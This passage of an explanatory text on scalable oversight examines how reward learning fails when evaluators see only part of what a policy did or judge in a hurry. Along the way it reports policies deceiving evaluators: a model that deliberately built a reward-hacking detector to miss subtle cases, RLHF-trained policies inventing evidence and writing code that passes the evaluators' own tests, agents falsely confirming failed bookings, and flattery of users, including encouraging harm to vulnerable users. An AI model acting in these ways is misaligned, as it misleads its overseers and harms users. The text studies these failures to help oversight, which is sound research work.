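Developers can only estimate what an evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues proved that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in this estimate causes only a small error in the learned returns. If the estimate is off by at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, the error in the returns is at most a constant times ρ times the size of the true returns.

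The constant can be large when the evaluator's choices barely reveal the return that matters. In the NumPy example, suppose she is 90% confident in a quiet success and the developers assume 92%. They calculate the value of success as 4.5 ÷ 0.92 = 4.9, close to the true value of 5. If she is 10% confident and they assume 12%, they get 0.5 ÷ 0.12 = 4.2, so the same two-percentage-point mistake produces an error nearly eight times as large.

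A starting belief is much harder to obtain. Evaluators read the same log differently, and nobody assigns a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced a log of several thousand lines. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about a few features that affect the reward, such as whether the assistant hid an error.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach. Its guarantee holds only if the assumed model of the evaluator's beliefs covers her actual beliefs. Standard training does not meet this condition because it assumes she knows what happened, so it learns the return her observations suggest. The same mismatch arises in weak-to-strong generalization, which trains a capable model on a weaker supervisor's judgements. Without further techniques, that method relies on the learning process tending towards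 the right goal despite the supervisor's errors.

Developers may be able to avoid modelling evaluators' beliefs by showing them more of what the policy did. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few judgements based on full observation, which take more work, with many based on partial observation. At the shop, an engineer could investigate every hundredth task fully, including the payment company's settings, and judge the others from the log.

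Even an evaluator who knows everything that has happened cannot observe the part of the intended reward that depends on the future. Lang and colleagues' theory assumes that everything that matters has happened by the time the evaluator gives feedback. *RLHS* (2025) studies feedback from people who mispredict the consequences of an interaction, including what they will do next and how it will turn out for them. For example, the engineer may see every command and still wrongly expect the new payment code to work next week.

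### A monitor that reads the whole trajectory

Language-model agents produce open-ended text, so developers can't list every trajectory that an evaluator might imagine. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) leave the evaluator's belief about the trajectory out of their method and train a second model, the monitor, to read everything the agent did. They cite a 2025 case in which someone asked a language model to build a detector for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward). The model wrote a plausible detector but deliberately designed it to miss subtle cases. A person who judged only the finished detector might well have approved it.

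In their method, the agent carries out a task and receives a reward, R_obs, based on the visible outcome. The monitor reads the trajectory and writes a critique that either points out deception or reports none. A fixed verifier, another language model supported by automatic checks, then gives the critique a score V:

| Critique | Score V |
|---|---|
| Correctly exposes deception, with evidence from the trajectory | +c |
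| Correctly reports no deception | 0 |
| Makes a false or unsupported accusation, or misses deception | −c |

Training adjusts the monitor to maximize V and the agent to maximize R_obs − λV, where λ sets the size of the penalty. In the CUDA example at even odds, with an undecided evaluator, half of the installations fail, and discarding errors looks 1 point better than normal logging. If the monitor caught every hidden failure, a penalty of more than 2 points per hidden failure would make discarding errors score worse than normal logging.

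Li and colleagues analyse the case where the monitor writes the best-scoring critique for every possible trajectory and the agent can't gain by behaving differently. They prove that the agent is then honest and the monitor accurate, provided that the verifier is perfect, the penalty is large enough, and at least one of the truly best policies is honest.

Their result also allows for some mistakes by the verifier. A correct critique should score at least c more than a wrong one. If the verifier's average score for every critique is off by less than c/2, the correct critique still scores higher, so the monitor has a reason to write it. The penalties must also remain large enough to deter the agent.

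The verifier's error must stay within c/2 for every possible trajectory and critique, which is a strict condition. If the verifier consistently misjudges one kind of deception by more than that, the guarantee no longer holds. Policies can over-optimize reward models, so there is reason to worry that training would lead the agent to that weakness.

Li and colleagues tested the method on language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0% more than the strongest alternative. It also raised the rate of success without deception by 15.3% in answering questions with a search tool and by 39.8% in simulated online shopping. The gains remained when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent it was monitoring. However, these results come from small models on benchmark tasks, and the monitor can find only problems that leave evidence in the trajectory.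 For example, it can detect a command that changes the payment company's settings, but not a double charge that the change will cause next week.

### The informed-oversight problem

A complete record of a policy's actions can still omit information that evaluators need to judge them. Suppose the coding assistant gives the engineer a neat function that it memorized during training from another company's private code. She needs to know where the function came from to judge it properly, but she can't learn this from the commands the assistant ran or the files it opened, because the information exists only in the assistant's parameters.

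Evaluators who cannot see everything a policy did face the *informed-oversight problem*. An overseer must be able to find out whatever the policy knows that affects how good its action is, including its reasons for choosing that action. The Arbital article *Informed oversight* describes two agents, A and B. A chooses an action y, and B, its overseer, wants the action to have a high value U(y). B can only reward A according to B(y), an estimate of that value.

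The two goals coincide if B(y) is an efficient estimate relative to A, which roughly means that A has no information it could use to predict B's mistakes. Suppose the true value of the copied function is 2 and that of an original one is 7, but the engineer doesn't know about the copying and scores them 8 and 7. If the assistant has information that distinguishes them, training can teach it to choose the copied function, which earns an extra point. If the engineer had the same information, she would score the copied function 2, and the assistant would earn more by writing its own.

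Arbital points out that B can fail even if it is smarter than A, because discovering a fact can be much harder than creating the situation that makes it true. A simple program can multiply two large primes, but a brilliant mathematician who sees only the product may never find them. Similarly, the engineer may understand payments far better than the assistant and still be unable to tell where the assistant's code came from.

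One possible solution, discussed in *Informed oversight*, is to let the overseer see the policy's thought processes as well as its action. She would then have the policy's information, but only if she understood how it thinks. If the policy is a neural network, she would have to interpret its internal calculations, because the reasoning it writes down may leave things out. Lang and colleagues suggest letting evaluators ask the policy about things they can't observe, which would bring them closer to full observation. At the time, researchers had not found a reliable way to get a model to reveal what it knows in terms that people understand.

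Another approach, proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and discussed by Saunders in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, is to train an agent to maximize the overseer's evaluation of its action plus a score for how informative its explanation is. The two goals conflict when a good explanation would lower the evaluation. Suppose the copied function scores 8 without a useful explanation and 2 if the assistant reveals its source. With a bonus of 3 for an informative explanation, revealing the source earns only 5, so the assistant does better by not revealing it. A bonus of more than 6 would make the explanation worthwhile, but it could also favour actions that are easy to explain over better ones. The overseer would also have to recognize when an explanation has left something out.

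## What does a hurried comparison reveal?

An evaluator in a hurry can miss a visible fault. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as a form of partial observability, because evaluators with limited time, attention or care can overlook information that is available to them.

Suppose several engineers at the online shop compare two fixes for the double charge, and their votes split almost evenly. The fixes may be equally good, or one may fail when two payments arrive at the same instant and most of the engineers did not look long enough to notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, calls the first case "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". The Bradley–Terry formula gives a small difference in reward in both cases.

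### The attention multiplier

The log odds of choosing A over B are the natural logarithm of A's probability divided by B's. They are 0 for an even split and positive when A wins more often. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the log odds equal the reward difference. Xing uses a longer formula:

log odds = η + βΔ

Here Δ is the difference in intended reward. The attention multiplier β, which is never negative, measures how strongly that difference affects her choice. The default tendency η measures how much she favours one output for other reasons, such as its position or a familiar format. The table uses invented values.

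| Situation | Δ | β | η | Log odds | Evaluators choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is much better, and this is easy to see | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 95% |
| A is slightly better, and this is easy to see | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 57% |
| A is much better, but this is hard to see | 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 57% |
| A is much worse, but its format is familiar | −3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 57% |

The formula comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the effort of gathering information. The evaluator maximizes the expected value of her choice minus κ times the information she uses, where κ is the penalty per unit. Her best strategy gives a formula of this kind, with β = 1/κ, so if κ is ten times as large, a real difference has a tenth of the effect on her log odds. The default tendency reflects how often she would choose each output, averaged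 over all the evidence she might encounter.

Xing uses the formula as a simplified model that the theory motivates but does not fully derive. The theory describes her choices given a particular set of evidence, but it does not determine the overall share of votes when the evidence varies. Xing also lets η include order and format effects that the theory does not cover. In practice, β combines attention, effort and skill, so a low value does not necessarily mean an evaluator was careless.

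### When every majority is right but the ranking is wrong

If β is the same for every pair and there is no default tendency, limited attention shrinks all the reward differences by the same factor, so the ranking does not change. Problems arise when some differences are easier to notice than others.

Xing gives an example with three outputs, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. At the shop, B and C might change the same few lines, so engineers can easily see which is better. A might rewrite a dozen files, which makes it harder to compare with either. The log odds are 1 unit for A over B, 1 unit for A over C and 5 units for B over C. The table shows the votes when a unit is 0.1.

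| Comparison | True difference | β | Log odds | Actual vote for the better fix | Vote predicted by the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 48.3% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 56.6% |
| B over C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 58.3% |

No set of rewards can reproduce these votes exactly. If A is 1 unit above B and B is 5 units above C, A should be 6 units above C, but the votes put it only 1 unit above. Bradley–Terry training still looks for the closest fit. When the log odds are small and evaluators compare each pair equally often, this is approximately a least-squares problem. With C's reward set to 0, and x and y as the rewards of A and B in units, training minimizes

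(x − y − 1)² + (x − 1)² + (y − 5)²

The solution is x = 8/3 and y = 10/3, so B outranks A even though A is the best fix and won both of its comparisons. The votes are inconsistent by 5 units, and training spreads this error evenly, moving each difference by 5/3 units, which is enough to reverse A's 1-unit lead over B. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would give the same result, and a policy trained on these rewards would learn to prefer fixes like B.

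The reversal depends on the size of the log odds. Xing reports that it still occurs when a unit is 0.4. When a unit is 1, solving the equations exactly puts A back in first place. The reversal also depends on how often people see each pair. In the least-squares version, comparing A with B twice as often as the other pairs makes A and B tie.

Counting majorities would give the correct ranking in this example, but it would fail in the last row of the first table, where the default tendency outweighs the difference that evaluators notice. It also requires several votes on each pair, and large-scale training on human feedback typically has only one (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025, *ResponseRank*).

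### Why more votes do not separate reward from attention

Three rows of the first table produce the same 57% vote. A million more votes would make that percentage more precise but would not show which row is true. Xing proves that for any rewards and any attention multipliers, some set of default tendencies reproduces the votes exactly. Even if developers know there are no default tendencies, they can learn only the product βΔ from the votes. A larger reward model has the same problem because it learns from the same votes.

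This result applies to passive labels, which record people's choices without changing how they judge or measuring anything else. Suppose the shop asks a second group of engineers to compare the same fixes with more time. If the default tendency stays the same and attention rises from β₁ to β₂, the log odds change by

(β₂ − β₁)Δ

If the vote for A rises from 57% to 82%, the log odds rise from about 0.28 to 1.52, which means A is better. The size of Δ is still unknown because nobody has measured the two multipliers. If the vote doesn't change, the fixes may be equally good, or the extra time may not have helped the engineers notice the fault. Help from an AI system could also be used to raise attention, as long as it doesn't change the default tendency.

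Some methods account for differences in attention. According to Liu and colleagues, a common approach gives each evaluator a separate β, with higher values for people whose choices follow the rewards more closely. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes earlier work that adjusts β using clicks, time spent or predicted difficulty. A separate value for each person would not fix the three-output example, because the same people notice differences more easily in some pairs than in others.

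### How many hurried labels replace one careful label?

Suppose developers know that two outputs differ by δ but don't know which is better. They also know β, and there is no default tendency. To keep the chance of choosing wrongly at or below α, Xing shows that they need at least this many labels:

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

For a difference of 1 and a 5% chance of error, the top of the fraction is 4 × 0.9² = 3.24. With β = 1, the developers need at least four labels. With β = 0.1, they need at least 324, so one tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many labels. These are minimums for any method. With β = 0.1, a simple majority vote would need about 1,100 labels.

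The number of labels needed grows so quickly because the better output's lead shrinks in proportion to β, while the random error in the vote shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. A lead one-tenth as large therefore takes a hundred times as many labels to detect.

This matters when developers choose between quick and careful judgements. Suppose a ten-minute judgement has a β of 1 and a one-minute judgement has a β of 0.1. Four careful judgements take 40 minutes, but 324 quick ones take 5.4 hours. Quick judgements are more efficient only if attention falls slowly as people speed up. If the time is halved, β would have to stay above about 71% of its original value, since 0.71² is about one half. Xing doesn't measure how β changes with time, so developers would need to test this on their own task.

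Adding more quick labels also does not remove evaluators' default tendencies. If evaluators favour a familiar format so strongly that they usually choose the worse fix, more votes only make the wrong answer look more certain.

### Do real votes show this pattern?

Xing looked for such inconsistencies in visitors' votes from Chatbot Arena, using data with 57,477 comparisons among 64 models. Xing removed ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs from a connected group of 32 models.

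The test measures the cyclic share, which is the part of the squared log odds that no set of scores can explain. In the three-output example, it is 31%. Random variation creates some inconsistency even when a single score for each model explains people's choices, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting scores. The simulated sets had an average cyclic share of 2.5%, and 5% of the sets exceeded 3.5%. The real votes had a share of 4.2%, which random variation alone would be unlikely to produce (p = 0.008).

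The result is evidence against describing these votes with one score per model, but the inconsistency is small. The evidence was also weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). Xing points out that the votes pool many people and prompts, which could produce the same pattern without any lapse in attention. For example, programmers may prefer one model and people who want stories may prefer another, and the mix of these visitors may differ between pairs of models. Xing therefore describes the result as consistent with limited attention, but not as unique evidence for it.

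### Response time as a second source of information

Xing also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true difference was known. The slope, which plays the role of β, measures how strongly this difference affected a person's choices, and it ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. At the smallest difference, a person with no default tendency would choose correctly about 61% of the time with the lowest slope and 94% with the highest.

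A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, compared with 0.035 bits for response time. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. One response time provides little information, but over many judgements, response times add information that the choices lack.

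People were also more likely to choose a bar the longer they looked at it relative to the other. Each extra second was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as one step of real difference between the bars. This could be a default tendency, but people may also look longer at the bar they are already about to choose. Xing cautions that the experiment tested perception, not preferences, and that response time depends on difficulty. Judging an angle is also much simpler than judging a payment fix.

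#### What can response time distinguish?

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) connects choices and times through a drift-diffusion model. In this model, an evaluator gathers noisy evidence until it favours one output strongly enough for her to decide. Let μ be the average rate at which evidence for A accumulates, and a the amount she requires before choosing. Then

log odds = 2aμ

average time = (a/μ) × (share choosing A − share choosing B)

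In this model, a hurried evaluator requires less evidence, so her a is low. Developers can calculate only the product of a and μ from her choices, but they can calculate each one if they also use her response times. If they ignore the times and fix a at the same value for everyone, the model becomes the Bradley–Terry formula. The table applies the two equations to invented cases, with time in arbitrary units.

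| Case | True difference | Rate of evidence (μ) | Evidence required (a) | Evaluators choosing A | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar outputs, careful evaluators | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 57% | 0.25 |
| Very different outputs, hurried evaluators | 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 57% | 0.0025 |
| Very different outputs, but the difference is hard to see | 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 57% | 0.25 |

Response time distinguishes the second case from the first, because the hurried evaluators answer a hundred times faster. But it does not distinguish the third case from the first, because useful evidence accumulates slowly both when a fault is hard to see and when two fixes are similar. Xing suggests that response time could help separate a near-tie from a large difference that people have failed to resolve. Under this model, it can do so only when people failed because they stopped too early.

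*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a similar model to study reward models that must adapt to new people. It shows theoretically that choices alone are not always enough to learn a new person's rewards, and that adding response times removes this limitation. Response times may be easy to collect. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that researchers can recover them from time stamps even in experiments not designed to measure them.

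#### A test on real preference labels

Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether response times improve a reward model trained on text. Their method assumes that faster choices reflect stronger preferences, but compares times only within groups of similar judgements, such as those by the same person on texts of similar length. In simulations, it needed 61–83% of the data to match the accuracy of ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

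It did not work on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared pairs of answers, with four people judging each pair. The researchers trained reward models on one person's choice per pair and tested them on RewardBench 2.

| Information added to the choices | Average score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None | 52.6% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| A random order, for comparison | 47.7% |
| Agreement among the four evaluators | 55.6% |

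Response time was no more useful than a random order. It correlated with text length (0.47) but barely with agreement, which the researchers used as a stand-in for the strength of a preference (−0.05 overall and typically −0.08 for a single person). The recorded time also included explaining the choice and rating other qualities, which may have hidden any useful signal. A task where people only make a choice might give better results.

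Agreement was more useful, but it requires several people to judge each pair, and it can mislead just as the vote can. If all four evaluators miss an error in the longer answer and choose it, their agreement makes a bad label look reliable.

### Are slower labels better?

A faster method can still produce better labels. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to judge answers to 30 legal tasks. The researchers had prompted a language model to write these answers at three levels of quality. The lawyers compared pairs of answers for some tasks and, for others, scored each answer against a rubric written by legal experts.

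A comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes, and scoring one answer with a rubric took 4.73 minutes. The lawyers preferred the answer with the higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons. The rubric scores put the answers in the intended order 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half correct.

Some of this advantage may have come from judging answers by their length. Better answers tended to be longer, so the researchers rewrote the weaker answer in some pairs to make it the longer one and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. The estimate assumes that a better answer gains as much from being longer as it loses from being shorter. Length may also be part of quality, since a thorough legal answer often needs more space. Still, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the lawyers may have been faster partly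 because they relied on cues such as length.

In simpler work, greater accuracy came with slower work. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, split 307 image labellers into six groups that differed in instructions and pay. Clear rules increased accuracy by 14% compared with vague standards, and a bonus for accuracy increased it by 3%. The group with both was the most accurate, at about 87%, and the slowest, at 3.4 seconds per image. The fastest group had vague standards and no bonus, and the slowest took 32% longer.

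These results do not show that extra time caused the improvement, because clear rules may have made people both slower and more accurate. The legal study also compared two different ways of judging rather than one way at two speeds. Measuring the effect of hurry would require giving people the same task and instructions but different time limits.

Developers can also remove labels from people who seem unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing highly inconsistent evaluators reversed the majority's judgement about harm for 18.6% of prompts. It also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent answers leaned in one direction, so collecting more of them would not have cancelled out the errors. But a consistency test can miss inattentive people who make the same mistake every time,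 such as an engineer who never checks what happens when two payments arrive together.

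## Do policies learn to persuade hurried evaluators?

Training can exploit any mistake that evaluators make consistently, such as never testing two payments at once. Wen and colleagues studied whether training makes a policy's wrong outputs more convincing to real people. They used the programming task described earlier, in which ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, and a reading task, in which 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer.

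### Three minutes to check an answer

In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. The researchers hired 45 people and kept 35 after a trial round, dropping very inaccurate evaluators, especially those who agreed with whatever the policy argued. The remaining group was therefore probably harder to mislead.

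The policies were small open language models, Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. Wen and colleagues first trained them to imitate existing answers and programs, then used reinforcement learning. For reading, they tried a task-specific reward model, which predicted how people in an earlier study had judged such arguments with no time limit, and a general one, which predicted the votes of visitors to Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was the two-test rule described earlier.

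Evaluators judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version of the policy they were judging.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
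| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues report that with the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points to about 50%, no better than guessing between two answers. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept as correct. The researchers measured it on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so its increase reflects how convincing the wrong outputs were. In the first row, evaluators finished with an error rate above 50%, which is worse than chance.

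Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the reading evaluators under the two reward models, and for 90% of the programmers, so a few easily persuaded people did not cause the result. Evaluators did not reduce their effort either. The readers used their full three minutes before and after the policy's training, while the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

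### How wrong outputs became more convincing

Before reinforcement learning, the policy's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. One began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their logical errors were subtler. The policy invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it invented afterwards was more believable. On a question about open-access journals, the policy supported a wrong answer with made-up economic figures, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

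The wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators had to rely on the three to five tests they wrote themselves, and the programs often passed all of them. In one pair of wrong programs, the later one passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier one passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear structure made the error easy to find.

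Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the errors became more persuasive largely because those rewards were flawed.

These errors were also hard to detect automatically. The researchers tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Probing had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on this policy's programs.

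### Did the time limit cause the errors?

The experiment can't show how the time limit affected evaluators, because every reader had three minutes and every programmer had ten. The readers used all their time, so the limit probably constrained them, but nobody measured how many more errors they would have caught in half an hour.

The training rewards don't isolate the effect of time pressure either. The task-specific reward model learned from untimed judgements, yet training the policy on it increased hurried readers' false positive rate by 24.1 points, slightly more than training on the general reward model did.

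A direct test would randomly assign the same outputs to evaluators with short and long time limits. Suppose training raises the false positive rate from 41% to 65% at three minutes, but only from 20% to 22% at thirty. Most of the increase at three minutes would then be due to hurry. If the rate still rose by 24 points at thirty minutes, extra time would help people catch some errors but would not reduce the effect of training.

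### A reward model that could not see the passage

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that bugs may explain much of the result. They inspected the code and found that neither reward model received the passage. Without the passage, a reward model can't check quotations and can only reward arguments that sound right.

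The policy had little chance of finding the right answer either, because the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

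They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the general reward model. They also switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward model's score rose with it. In another run, they kept the newer model and the new instructions but shortened or removed the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, but it no longer fell as the reward model's score rose.

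Chandna and colleagues attribute the original over-optimization entirely to the missing text. Their last run does not support this, because the over-optimization disappeared while the text was still missing. The newer language model or the new instructions may have been enough to remove it, but the researchers did not test these changes separately. The original result is therefore fragile, and its cause is unclear.

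They also did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the corrected policy's remaining errors would be more convincing. To see roughly why this matters, suppose the false positive rate rises from 46.7% to 70.2% in both experiments.

| Experiment | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that evaluators accept, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48% → 50% | 22% → 35% |
| With full passages | 51% → 28% | 24% → 20% |

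In the second row, the policy becomes more persuasive when it is wrong, but it misleads people less often overall because it is wrong less often.

The programming experiment has received less scrutiny. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code shortened roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they did not retrain the programming policy to test this.

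The original researchers replied that the reward models were flawed by design, with the passage left out to represent a judge who has no time to check a long text. They added that shortened inputs are common in reinforcement learning software, and that they had never instructed the policy to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

This defence is only partly convincing. The people in the study had the passage, and even a hurried reader can look up one quotation. The human results show that a policy can become better at misleading people when its reward barely depends on the truth. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when developers give the policy and the reward model the information they need.

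### Training on users' ratings

Chatbot companies can also train on user ratings, such as a thumbs up or down, which cost them nothing to collect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied the risks of doing this. Carroll also co-wrote the critique above, which accepts that training on user feedback can encourage manipulation.

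Language models played the users in four kinds of conversation: therapy-like talks, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest policy, then trained it to produce more replies like the highly rated ones and fewer like the poorly rated ones. The starting policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already received safety training and rarely behaved badly, but harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds.

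In the booking conversations, the tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the policy mentioned the error, so the policy learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded or to question whether they should travel. The false confirmations resemble the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues describe, since the user overestimates a result she can't observe.

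#### Harm that averages hide

Harmful replies may earn good ratings from only some users. In one version of the therapy conversations, 2% of users were vulnerable, meaning that they gave good ratings when the policy encouraged a harmful habit. The policy saw a short description of each user's character, and it learned to encourage the habit with vulnerable users and respond appropriately to the others. A developer who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

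Paid evaluators are less exposed to this kind of targeting because the policy usually has no information about them. It can learn tricks that work on evaluators in general, but not a different trick for each person.

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harmful behaviour. Mixing safety examples into the training data had little effect, even when they made up 75% of it. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the policy replaced its false confirmations with subtler attempts to discourage travel.

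Standard tests did not reliably reveal the problem. Scores for toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) often barely changed after training. When only 2% of users in the therapy conversations were vulnerable, the scores showed no difference. Adding safety examples improved the scores without fixing the behaviour.

The researchers found similar effects in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters. However, their experiments involved no real users, and they acknowledge that their risky-choice conversations were unrealistic. The experiments show what training can do if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many people would reward them.

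### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

| Date | What OpenAI did |
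|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI took about three days to recognize the problem and about five to reverse it completely. The service had 500 million weekly users at the time.

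The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to OpenAI's existing rewards. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and the company reported no experiment separating the effects of the changes. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

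Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy specifically, although its researchers had discussed the risk. Managers weighed the favourable results against the testers' impressions and released the update. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release.

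The trial with users could not have settled the matter because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If people give a thumbs up to replies that agree with them, a more agreeable model will do well both in training and in the trial.

### When does training increase sycophancy?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition for this. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the policy can either agree or correct it. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer has the same reward, r₁, and every correction has the same reward, r₀. If τ is again the weight of the penalty for moving away from the initial policy, then

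odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp((r₁ − r₀)/τ)

Suppose the policy agrees 30% of the time before training and agreement earns 0.5 more reward. With τ = 1, it agrees 41% of the time after training. With τ = 0.25, which lets the policy move further, it agrees 76% of the time. If corrections earn 0.5 more instead, these figures fall to 21% and 5%. Training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which answers have the higher reward.

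In practice, rewards vary both among answers that agree with the user and among answers that correct them. The difference in average reward between the two groups then determines whether sycophancy rises or falls only when training is gentle. Stronger training gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average.

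The rewards depend in turn on evaluators' choices. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes those choices exactly, agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections when the log odds of evaluators choosing agreement, averaged over comparisons between the two, are positive. This average can be negative even when evaluators prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine comparisons, but only 1% of the time in a tenth. The log odds are 0.41 in each of the nine and −4.60 in the tenth, so the average is about −0.09 and gentle training would slightly reduce sycophancy.

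Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. With best-of-N sampling, choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on these questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

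They conclude that sycophancy comes from people's preferences, not from a failure of reward modelling. Their theory shows how this can happen, but their experiment can't confirm this explanation because they measured reward models' scores, not the human choices the models learned from. A high score for agreement could reflect a bias in those choices or an error in learning from them.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who asks a question also rates the answer, because that person is likely to hold any mistaken belief the question contains. User ratings always come from the person who asked. The researchers have not tested this suspicion, but developers could by asking independent evaluators to rate the same conversations.

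A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs could cancel the effect. In the example above, subtracting 0.5 from the reward for agreement would keep the rate at 30%. But developers would need an automatic way to detect agreement, and the policy might learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

### Other recent evidence

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF made responses more satisfying and more misleading. More than 80% of responses received the top rating after training, an increase of 48%. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common, including unverified claims and paltering (creating a false impression with true statements). On political questions, vague "weasel words" increased by about 9.8% and paltering by 4.1%.

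Other evidence points the other way. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compares public models trained only on example answers with versions that developers also trained on preference comparisons. It measures how often the models fake an answer instead of complying with a request or refusing it. The versions trained on preference comparisons faked slightly less often, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). The study's comparison covers only six models, so it could have missed a modest effect. Faking is also a narrower behaviour than sycophancy or misleading argument, so training could increase one of these without increasing the others.

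### Is the reward model wrong, or the person?

A policy can gain approval without becoming more accurate for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

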